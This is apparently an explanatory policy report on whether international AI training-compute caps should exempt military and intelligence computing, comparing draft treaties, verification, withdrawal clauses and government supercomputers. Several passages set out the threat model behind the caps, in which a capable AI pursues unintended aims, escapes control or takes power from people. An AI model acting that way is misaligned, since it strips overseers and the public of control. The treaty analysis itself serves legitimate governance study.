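# National-Security Exemptions for Government and Military Computing under International AI Training Caps

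## Training caps and the exemptions at issue

A training cap is an agreed limit on the total computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of data. More computation generally produces a more capable model. Several groups of researchers have proposed international treaties based on such a cap, mostly because they fear that AI systems much stronger than today's could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Such a treaty would have to state whether the cap also applies to computers run by or for armed forces, intelligence agencies and national laboratories.

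No international cap on AI training exists today. The nearest thing is a promise of "joint guardrails" for AI, which President Trump said he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on after they met in November 2026. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit how they train it. Two months before the meeting, Trump had rejected outright a slowdown proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Hsiao's *The case for an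 AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), even Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. Evidence about how a military exemption would work therefore comes from analogies with treaties on other subjects.

### What a cap counts

Training caps are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Training takes so many of these steps that totals are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

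Training caps limit the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a second-best choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty so far, says that limiting a model's capabilities would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. A treaty meant to prevent the creation of a dangerous model has to apply before the model can be tested. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training and an inspector can check it afterwards, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. A numerical limit also leaves diplomats less to dispute than a word like "advanced".

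Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires, by a factor of about three each year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A fixed cap would therefore allow stronger models every year. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a cap would not pause AI development even if negotiators set it below the scale of current training.

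There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The European Union's AI Act also counts later refinement and the generation of synthetic training data. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for later refinement, which would apply to models that already exist. The definition matters particularly for armed forces, because a defence ministry that buys a commercial model and trains it further on secret material might stay far below a limit on pre-training but still reach a limit on later refinement.

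Laws already contain compute thresholds, but a developer who crosses one has to report or test something, whereas a cap would require the developer to stop. The AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports from developers above 10^26 FLOP, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a standard trigger for additional scrutiny.

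A cap on total training compute also differs from a cap on a machine's speed. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One such chip at full speed would need 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. Sixteen of them, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need two years, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at their rated speed. A limit on speed therefore makes large models take too long to train to be worthwhile, though it forbids no particular model.

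The two limits also require different inspections. Counting the chips and reading their ratings is roughly enough to check speed. To check a total, an inspector has to know what the chips were doing and for how long, and a military laboratory is likely to be much less willing to disclose that.

### Where the proposals put the ceiling

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four give a numerical threshold; the others concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025).

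| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above | Speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The strictest ceiling is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Even proposals with the same ceiling can differ considerably in the computing speed they allow. Miotti and colleagues would allow a machine of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a machine at that limit would reach the same total in under four months.

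The value of an exemption depends largely on the level of the cap. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a defence ministry would need an exemption to train a model equal to either of these, and dozens of ministries might want one. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, exemptions would matter only to the few governments able to assemble a computing cluster large enough to exceed it.

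### Government compute and its blurred edges

Government compute here means AI computing that armed forces, intelligence agencies or national laboratories own or have dedicated to their use, including machines that contractors run for them. This clearly includes a cluster inside a weapons laboratory and excludes a start-up's cluster, but treaty lawyers could argue either way about a good deal of hardware between these two cases.

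Suppose that an intelligence agency rents a wing of a commercial data centre for six months, or that a private company trains a model on its own chips under a defence contract and later sells a version to the public. Scher and colleagues expect something close to the second case. They think a private company, potentially in partnership with government agencies, would be the likely builder of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The training run most important to cap could then be one that both a firm and a ministry can claim as theirs.

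If the exemption covered only computers that the government owns, it would miss the ones it rents. An exemption based on purpose would cover rented machines, but someone would have to verify the purpose, which the agency often keeps secret. Either way, a company that wanted to train past the cap would have a reason to seek a government customer.

Public knowledge of who owns AI chips is also incomplete. Using counts from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide have a known corporate owner. They think further tracing would probably account for much of the rest and still leave on the order of a million chips unexplained. Those chips do not necessarily belong to governments, but applying a treaty that treats government chips differently requires identifying them, and at present nobody outside the agencies could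 draw up the full list.

### Exceeding the cap and escaping inspection

A national-security exemption is any treaty term that frees government compute from the training cap, from inspection, or from both. The word "exemption" covers both freedoms, though governments want them for different reasons.

An exemption from the cap lets an army or a laboratory train a larger model than anyone else may. Governments might want this for military advantage, or because they fear a rival is already seeking it. An exemption from inspection holds the government to the cap but lets it refuse foreign inspectors. Ordinary secrecy is enough reason to want this second exemption, since a computer that trains a modest model may also be used to simulate warheads. Scher and colleagues propose that, for any run above their monitoring level, the state open all its training code and data to supervised review and that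 American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve the run in writing. A general who has no wish to exceed the cap could still refuse those terms.

A treaty could also let a government train above the ceiling but still require inspectors to monitor the training. The same draft allows some civilian work above the ceiling on this condition.

Exempting a government from inspection alone can concede more than it appears to, because other states can't tell whether the government is obeying the cap that still binds it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, and they find that satellites can reliably identify facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. A satellite image of an exempt laboratory would show a rival that the machine exists and roughly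 how big it is, but not how long any training run had lasted, so the rival would have to take compliance with the cap on trust.

### Five forms of exemption

An exemption can take at least five forms. The sample clauses are inventions for illustration, and none comes from a real draft.

A scope exclusion places an activity outside the treaty altogether: "This Agreement does not apply to activities for the purposes of national defence." It grants both freedoms at once, and the state does not have to declare the activity or give a reason. The breadth of the exclusion then depends on who decides what counts as defence.

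A self-judging exception leaves the activity inside the treaty but lets each state decide when its security justifies an exemption: "Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from taking any action that it considers necessary for its essential security." Without the words "it considers", other parties could dispute whether the action was necessary. The clause resembles the right to withdraw because of extraordinary events, which Finke finds in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But withdrawal is a public act with a notice period, and it ends the state's membership. A state that relies on a self-judging exception remains a member in good standing, and it may not have to announce that it has used the clause unless the treaty requires notice.

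Managed access is much narrower and does not permit the host to exceed the cap. The host must admit inspectors but may hide sensitive items from them: "The inspected Party may shroud equipment and withhold data unrelated to this Agreement, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance by other means." Whether this works depends on how much inspectors can establish about a computation while the host hides parts of it.

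A declared allowance gives governments a fixed and disclosed amount of computing or training above the general cap: "Each Party may use up to 10^26 FLOP a year for government training runs above the ceiling, and shall declare each run before it begins." Other states can plan around a known limit. The drawback for the military is disclosure, since a rival can infer something about the scale of a programme even from a bare total. Without inspection, other states must also rely on the government's own report of how much it used.

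In a reserved joint project, governments may exceed the ceiling only together: "Only the Joint Laboratory, which the Parties own and govern in common, may train a model above the ceiling." Researchers have proposed versions of this for safety reasons, not to give militaries a privilege. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a Multinational AGI Consortium with the sole right to train above 10^24 FLOP, and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would take over at 10^23 FLOP and itself face an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under such a scheme, no country's military could exceed the ceiling alone, but much depends on which governments sit on the board and who may take the finished model for their own use.

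### Consent and equality

The argument for granting some exemption is that a cap needs the consent of the United States and China. Without them, it would miss most of the training it is meant to limit, and other countries cannot outvote them into a treaty. Such governments would have to overcome the view, described in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), that unimpeded AI development is necessary to protect national security in an arms race, though the paper itself proposes that companies use fewer FLOP. Finke adds that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, and assumes that little besides reputation would make a great power comply. If that is right, a narrow, open exemption may be safer than a strict rule that a military breaks in secret.

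An exemption can use the same words for every state and still benefit only a few. "Each Party may" gives Uruguay and the United States the same right, but only the United States has the computing hardware to use it. Excluded states, those that neither lead in AI nor control the supply of advanced chips, would give up large-scale training in exchange for a permission of no practical value to them. The discrimination objection is that the treaty binds weaker states to limits that the strongest escape. The exemption also weakens the safety case for the treaty, because a model too dangerous for a company to train is no safer if a government trains it.

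Talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 divided states in a similar way. Nearly 100 wanted a legally binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The forum works by consensus, and its 128 members settled on a text that leaves open whether any rules agreed by 2028 will be binding. The parallel with training is loose because the talks concern weapons in the field, but it suggests that leading military powers will resist binding limits even when most other governments want them.

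How much equality a cap would sacrifice to win the leading states' consent depends on the form of the exemption. Managed access would keep every state under the same ceiling, and the other states would mainly lose some certainty about compliance. A scope exclusion for defence would apply the ceiling to civilian laboratories everywhere but exempt all armed forces, which in practice would help only those that can afford to train above it.

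## Draft AI treaties and whether they bind armed forces

Two of the proposals for a training cap are complete draft treaties. Both apply the cap to armed forces, and neither has a clause exempting government compute. They are less strict about inspection, and the newer draft's voting rules would let the United States and China keep inspectors out of some of their own military sites.

### A ban on "civilian or military" systems

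The older draft is by Andrea Miotti, who was then at the AI company Conjecture and was later the lead author of *A Narrow Path*. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) asks each government to prohibit "civilian or military" systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A further clause prohibits AI of human-level ability for civilian or military purposes, however little computation it took to train, so a defence ministry could not escape the treaty by training such a system more efficiently.

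The ban also covers possession and use, so an army that had never trained a model would still break the treaty by running a commercial one above the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by the middle of 2025. Miotti's draft makes no exception for existing models, so armed forces would apparently have to give theirs up, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models.

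Miotti's draft leaves most of the hard questions about inspection to later negotiation. Governments would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, with no exception for defence sites, and the reporting system would have to make it possible to detect secret facilities. But governments promise only to negotiate in good faith over admitting independent evaluators and creating a verification agency. A government could ratify the treaty, accept the cap on its armed forces and then argue for years about who may enter a weapons laboratory. Reports of suspected violations would go to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

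### The joint project that may exceed the limit

Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, proposes an earlier version of the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that Scholefield and colleagues describe, with the same sole right to train above the ceiling. MAGIC would be the world's only project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Scientists from all signatory countries would work there behind closed doors, on an isolated network and with security clearances. They would first study how to control powerful systems, and would build them only once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe.

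MAGIC would also set the ceiling for everyone else and revise it as algorithms improved. A government that distrusted the consortium could suspect it of keeping the ceiling low to protect its own monopoly, even if the real reason was caution.

The draft treaty makes no exception for the consortium. It obliges every government to prohibit systems above the limit, so, read literally, it would require a country hosting the consortium to keep it within the limit. The agency envisioned in the treaty may study very powerful AI and may raise or lift the limit, but the text does not exempt the agency itself. Negotiators who wanted a joint project would have to add an exemption to the treaty.

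A joint project would be a poor substitute for a defence ministry's own exemption, because the ministry could hardly train a model on secret data in front of foreign colleagues and would gain no lead over the other members. Miotti wants the benefits of safe AI to reach the whole world but sets no rule on members' military use of the finished model. If each member could copy the model for its army, the consortium would supply all their militaries, and the cap would in practice restrict only those outside it.

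Finke also warns that a global project may need more cooperation than states have ever managed, and that if it succeeded it could become powerful compared with any one of its members. Scher and colleagues also want a globally monitored project eventually, but they list it as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Under their plan, therefore, no joint laboratory would train above the ceiling while the restrictions were in force.

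### How the newer draft binds the state itself

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wrote a draft treaty that limits AI training. In its article on training, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction conduct them. The article does not mention armed forces, but the first promise covers them because they are part of the state, and the second covers their contractors.

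The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend an oversized training run by citing its purpose, such as planning supply routes. Inspectors may authorise exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the inspectorate considers safe, and some of these could exceed the ceiling. A defence project might conceivably qualify as one of the "other activities". But the United States and China could each veto the authorisation, and neither seems likely to approve a larger military model for the other.

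Smaller military runs would also be open to foreign scrutiny. Above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to submit its code and data for review, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, use only techniques from an approved list, and hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished version. According to the commentary on the draft, some training data is expected to be classified, and safeguards against copying and disclosure are required. If the state withheld too much data, the inspectorate could refuse the run. An intelligence agency that wanted to train a model on intercepted messages would then have to show them to inspectors or keep the run below the threshold. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the agency could still do a little training in complete secrecy.

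The hardware rules cover more of the computing in government laboratories. They apply to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft's examples include "every supercomputer". Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would register the location, type and number of the AI chips in such clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The clusters would then be under continuous verification, which could involve resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work to check the declaration.

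Scher and colleagues propose a form of managed access for sensitive sites. Verification may vary with a facility's importance to national security, so a military site could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. They acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and that verification risks leaking secrets. They still insist on verifying that the computers are not doing prohibited work. They also warn that different rules for different sites could damage the treaty if other states saw the rules as unfair.

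The consequence of failed managed access is probably more important than the concession itself. If the inspectorate decides that its methods can't give enough assurance, the state must switch off the AI hardware, so a laboratory that hid too much would lose the use of its machine. Secrecy clauses usually have the opposite effect, letting the host keep operating even though the inspectors' questions remain unresolved.

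Under this draft, exempting an army from the cap alone would not give it much freedom, because a separate article bars governments from conducting or allowing some AI research. The ban covers research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. To free a military programme fully, negotiators would have to amend the articles on training, chips and research, and the other parties would notice each change.

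### Two members with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. All its proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions.

The vetoes held by the United States and China would both restrain and protect their armed forces. Each country could block the other's military training above 10^22 FLOP by withholding its inspectors' approval. But an inspection of a suspected secret site, called a challenge inspection, would need the consent of both Council members, and the draft does not require a member to abstain when the site is its own. Either country could therefore refuse a search of its own weapons laboratories or bases, while a state outside the Council would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

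The same voting rule applies when the Council decides whether a state has violated the agreement. Either member could veto an inspectorate order to switch off that member's hardware. The Council can amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties, so the two governments could later agree on a military exemption for themselves. The ceiling formally applies to all armed forces, but those of the two governments could avoid some of the checks.

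This protection is limited, because ordinary monitoring of registered sites does not require a new vote each time, and both countries would receive everything the inspectorate learned and continue to spy on each other. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help reveal hidden clusters, since even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Smuggling makes those records less reliable, and they estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already reached China illegally.

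Because espionage may fail inside military facilities, the draft treaty also relies partly on whistleblowers. It would protect officials and contractors from dismissal, prosecution and imprisonment if they report a secret cluster, and other countries would offer them asylum. A technician at a weapons laboratory could take evidence of a violation to foreign inspectors, and the government would have no right to punish the disclosure. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept this easily.

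A veto also does not stop another state from acting alone. As a last resort, and on credible evidence of a violation, any party may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A great power that blocked an inspection might therefore alarm its rival into taking one of these more dangerous steps. It is uncertain whether any state would attack a data centre in the United States or China, since both countries have nuclear weapons.

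### What the cap is meant to prevent

The case against exempting anyone rests on how developers make AI models. Engineers do not program a model's behaviour directly, and nobody can yet set its goals by hand or predict from its parameters how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable model could pursue aims nobody intended and permanently take power away from people.

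None of these steps depends on who owns the computer. An army's model acquires its behaviour through the same process as a company's, and military engineers have no better way to predict it. Military secrecy could increase the danger by leaving fewer people to notice a fault. It could also help a little, since isolated networks and strict access rules make it harder to steal a model and perhaps harder for the model to escape. Miotti wants the same precautions for MAGIC, but still wants evidence of safety before MAGIC builds anything more powerful.

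The argument against a defence exemption is weaker if the cap has a narrower purpose. If governments wanted only to stop companies from selling models that help criminals make biological weapons, exempting defence would reduce safety much less, because criminals could not reach a model on a classified network unless someone stole it. Neither draft treaty is that narrow. The preamble to Miotti's draft names both uncontrolled AI and human misuse, and does not limit misuse to private individuals.

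Scher and colleagues mention several other dangers that a halt could reduce, and an exemption would affect each of them differently. A secret military model would add little to job losses from automation. But exempting armed forces would directly defeat the purpose of a halt meant to stop AI from undermining nuclear deterrence and tempting a government to strike first. Exempting intelligence agencies would likewise defeat the purpose of a halt meant to prevent mass surveillance. An exemption therefore fits a cap aimed at commerce or private crime, but is poorly suited to one aimed at war, repression or loss of control.

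A treaty could also cover only civilian AI, as Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 for international governance. A training cap with that scope would in effect exclude defence. This would suit a treaty about the safety of commercial products. Under a treaty against loss of control, the danger would remain, but it would move to the laboratories that outsiders can see least.

Governments may support the same training ceiling for different reasons. Scher and colleagues sensibly hope to attract people who do not share their main fear, but such a coalition could agree on a ceiling and then split as soon as a defence ministry asked for an exemption. Ministers who had joined to protect jobs would see little harm in the exemption, while those who feared losing control of AI would think it defeated the treaty's purpose.

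### Sovereignty and the risk of cheating

The practical reply to the loss-of-control argument is that a universal ban protects nobody if armed forces ignore it. Finke's warning that a treaty can preserve too little sovereignty applies most strongly to armed forces. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about other policies, so they will want a plausible way out of a treaty. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which leaves damage to reputation as the main deterrent. A state that trained in secret without being discovered would avoid that damage.

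The strength of this reply depends on how much governments fear AI. Finke expects governments that take large-scale AI risk more seriously to care less about sovereignty, and cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted international inspections they might otherwise have found intrusive. A government persuaded of the danger might accept similar inspections of its military computers. A half-persuaded government would be more likely to demand an exemption, and to cheat if refused one. Governments worried enough to agree to a strict cap would therefore have less need for an exemption.

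Finke recommends preserving sovereignty by letting states leave the treaty, and does not discuss exempting armed forces. The argument about sovereignty does not directly support such an exemption, which can itself give states a reason to cheat. A government that saw a rival's army legally training above the ceiling might decide that obeying was too risky, particularly if it lacked the hardware to use the same exemption.

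### Leaving on four months' notice

Under this proposal, a state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty had been far behind, then acquired enough chips to train at the limit and started building a data centre for them, the signatories would have time to respond before it caught up. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

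The two draft treaties would make a state wait longer. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve. During those twelve months, the state would also have to surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Withdrawal under that draft therefore could not replace an exemption, because an army that persuaded its government to leave in order to train a larger model would have nothing to train it on.

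Finke attaches no such condition, so a state that withdrew could keep its chips. How long it then took to exceed the old ceiling would depend on how high the ceiling was and how large the state's machine was.

| Size of machine | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | under 3 hours | 4 months |

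The times for 10^24 FLOP follow from Scher and colleagues' figures, which assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. The times for 10^27 FLOP are a thousand times longer. Under the 10^24 ceiling, almost all of the delay is the notice period. A government with 10,000 H100-equivalents that gave notice in January and left in May could exceed that ceiling two days after leaving. Under the 10^27 ceiling, a government with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need four months after leaving.

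A state could use the four-month notice period before withdrawal to prepare data, software and staff. Finke sees this problem in a treaty with a fixed expiry date, where developers could get ready to resume training, and the problem seems to apply equally here. But rivals would have the same four months and could give notice themselves. Withdrawal therefore lets a military keep up with others, but gives it much less of the surprise or lasting lead that it might want from an exemption.

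Withdrawal is also poorly suited to a limited military need. A government that leaves the treaty frees its companies as well as its army, and loses the treaty's limits on its rivals. A defence ministry that wanted a single large training run might find that trade-off absurd. An agency that didn't want to exceed the cap, but only to keep foreign inspectors away from its computers, would gain nothing from a right to withdraw while the state remained a member.

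Finke recommends the withdrawal clause only because a capable country might remain outside the treaty. If every state able to train frontier models signed, Finke would omit the clause, and those states' armed forces would have neither an exemption nor a way to withdraw. The treaty would protect people best in that situation, but the armed forces would also sacrifice the most, and the case for a clause to soften that sacrifice would be weakest.

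Past treaties give mixed evidence on whether governments use withdrawal clauses when they want military freedom. The United States did so in 2002, when it openly left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from developing protection against terrorists and hostile states.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a less comforting example. A member can leave with three months' notice, less than Finke proposes for AI, and no state has ever done so. Yet Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. The government had cheated in secret even though it could have left openly. The comparison is imperfect because the convention has no inspectors, which made cheating much easier than it would be under a monitored cap. It still suggests that a right to leave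 does little to prevent secret military programmes unless someone can also check for them.

An expiry date could reduce what armed forces sacrifice under a treaty, because they would give up larger training runs only for a limited time. Finke proposes that the first agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when larger runs would be safe. The loss would also shrink if algorithms continued to improve. If efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needs about 240 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research behind such gains, which would keep the cap effective but also prevent the military's loss from shrinking.

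## What government AI computing could do outside a cap

How much an exemption would help a government depends on which computers it could use and how quickly they could exceed the cap. The United States publishes much more about its laboratory supercomputers than about the machines that handle secret work. It also relies heavily on models that private companies train, so a list of government computers covers only part of what an exemption would affect.

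### American and Chinese machines

The largest machine announced so far is Solstice, which the US Department of Energy plans for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The department oversees the country's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and another machine, Equinox, will have 10,000. Researchers will use both to train "new frontier models" for open science, though NVIDIA (2025) also lists security among Solstice's purposes.

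It isn't clear that either machine exists yet. The department expected Equinox in 2026, but an undated page from Argonne National Laboratory describes both as still "in the planning stages". The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood could not tell who was paying for Solstice. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the laboratory asked companies to help finance and use a centre with 100,000 chips on its grounds. The centre may be Solstice under another name, since the size, site and chip supplier match. If it is a separate project, the planned total rises by 100,000 chips.

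Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is smaller but already running. It opened to scientists in November 2026 with more than 4,000 chips from the American company AMD, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. AMD paid part of the cost. About half of the machine's time supports the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, and the other half goes to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

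President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. A year later it had 297 projects in fields including health, energy and national security, and its partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The programme therefore mixes civilian and military research, and public and private hardware.

The weapons laboratories have relied on supercomputers since nuclear testing ended. Los Alamos expects to have two new ones, Mission and Vision, fully working in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

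| Machine | Site | Published size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell chips | planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell chips | due in 2026, arrival unconfirmed |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD chips | running |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | no chip count in the announcement | due in 2027 and 2028 |
| LineShine | Shenzhen | 2.198 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic | running |

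LineShine, at China's National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the Top500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026. The organisers reported no other big system from China, but the ranking covers only machines whose operators submit results, and armies have little reason to do so. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian institutions to support the armed forces, also makes it harder to infer a machine's use from its owner.

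The ranking is also a poor guide to AI training, because it measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Lux was designed mainly for AI, but it ranks fourteenth and scores a tenth as high as LineShine. A treaty register based on this ranking would badly underrate Lux's capacity for AI training.

Cloud companies also run separate data centres for classified government work. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from eight companies on its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for the US Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* counted seven. These counts don't show how many chips run those models or whether the same chips could train new ones.

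### How long each machine would need

A simple formula gives the time that a machine needs to reach a ceiling:

time in seconds = training total in FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 989 trillion × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

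These times are two and a half times as long as those given earlier for a state that leaves a treaty, because the earlier figures assumed 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed and these assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40%. Negotiators would have to settle such assumptions before they could agree on how dangerous a machine was.

TechRadar reports that Lux has a top speed of 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips of this type generally run 16-bit arithmetic at half that speed, which gives 10 exaflops, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 600 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

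| Machine | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| Lux, about 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

The last row is a cautious estimate for Solstice because it counts each Blackwell chip as one H100. A Blackwell chip is at least twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so Solstice would probably need two weeks or less to reach 10^26 FLOP and under five months to reach 10^27.

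LineShine's score in the ranking test gives only a rough indication of how fast it could train an AI model. If it trained at the rate it achieved in the test, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days. Training might be faster with lower-precision numbers, or slower because data flows irregularly in AI training.

Under the strictest proposed ceiling, an exemption would be valuable even for a single ordinary laboratory machine. Lux could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in under twelve days. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, Lux would be nearly useless for exceeding the cap, and even Solstice would need months to do so with one model.

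The table assumes that one project gets the whole machine, which is unlikely in normal times. Argonne's director expects thousands of researchers to use Solstice and Equinox. A project with a tenth of Solstice would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but would need most of a year to reach 10^26. In a crisis, a government could take the machine away from its other users, and rivals would have to plan for that possibility.

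### Models from private companies

The Pentagon has chosen to build on commercial AI. In September 2026 its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, its platform for frontier models, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department beforehand. MeriTalk also quotes him as wanting to "harness" American companies' commercial lead.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard that reliance is to undo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks. In contract talks, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic cut its restrictions from 25 pages to two conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting. It would not allow domestic surveillance of Americans or fully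 autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a judge in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

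Claude remained in military use for months after the February order. The Pentagon confirmed only in October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Sources told the BBC that until about a week earlier the Pentagon was still using Claude to analyse intelligence and support operations against Iran. La Nación's *Es oficial*, which carries the BBC's reporting, adds that Claude was difficult to remove quickly because it was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The Air Force had told contractors to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, then withdrew the deadline about a month later.

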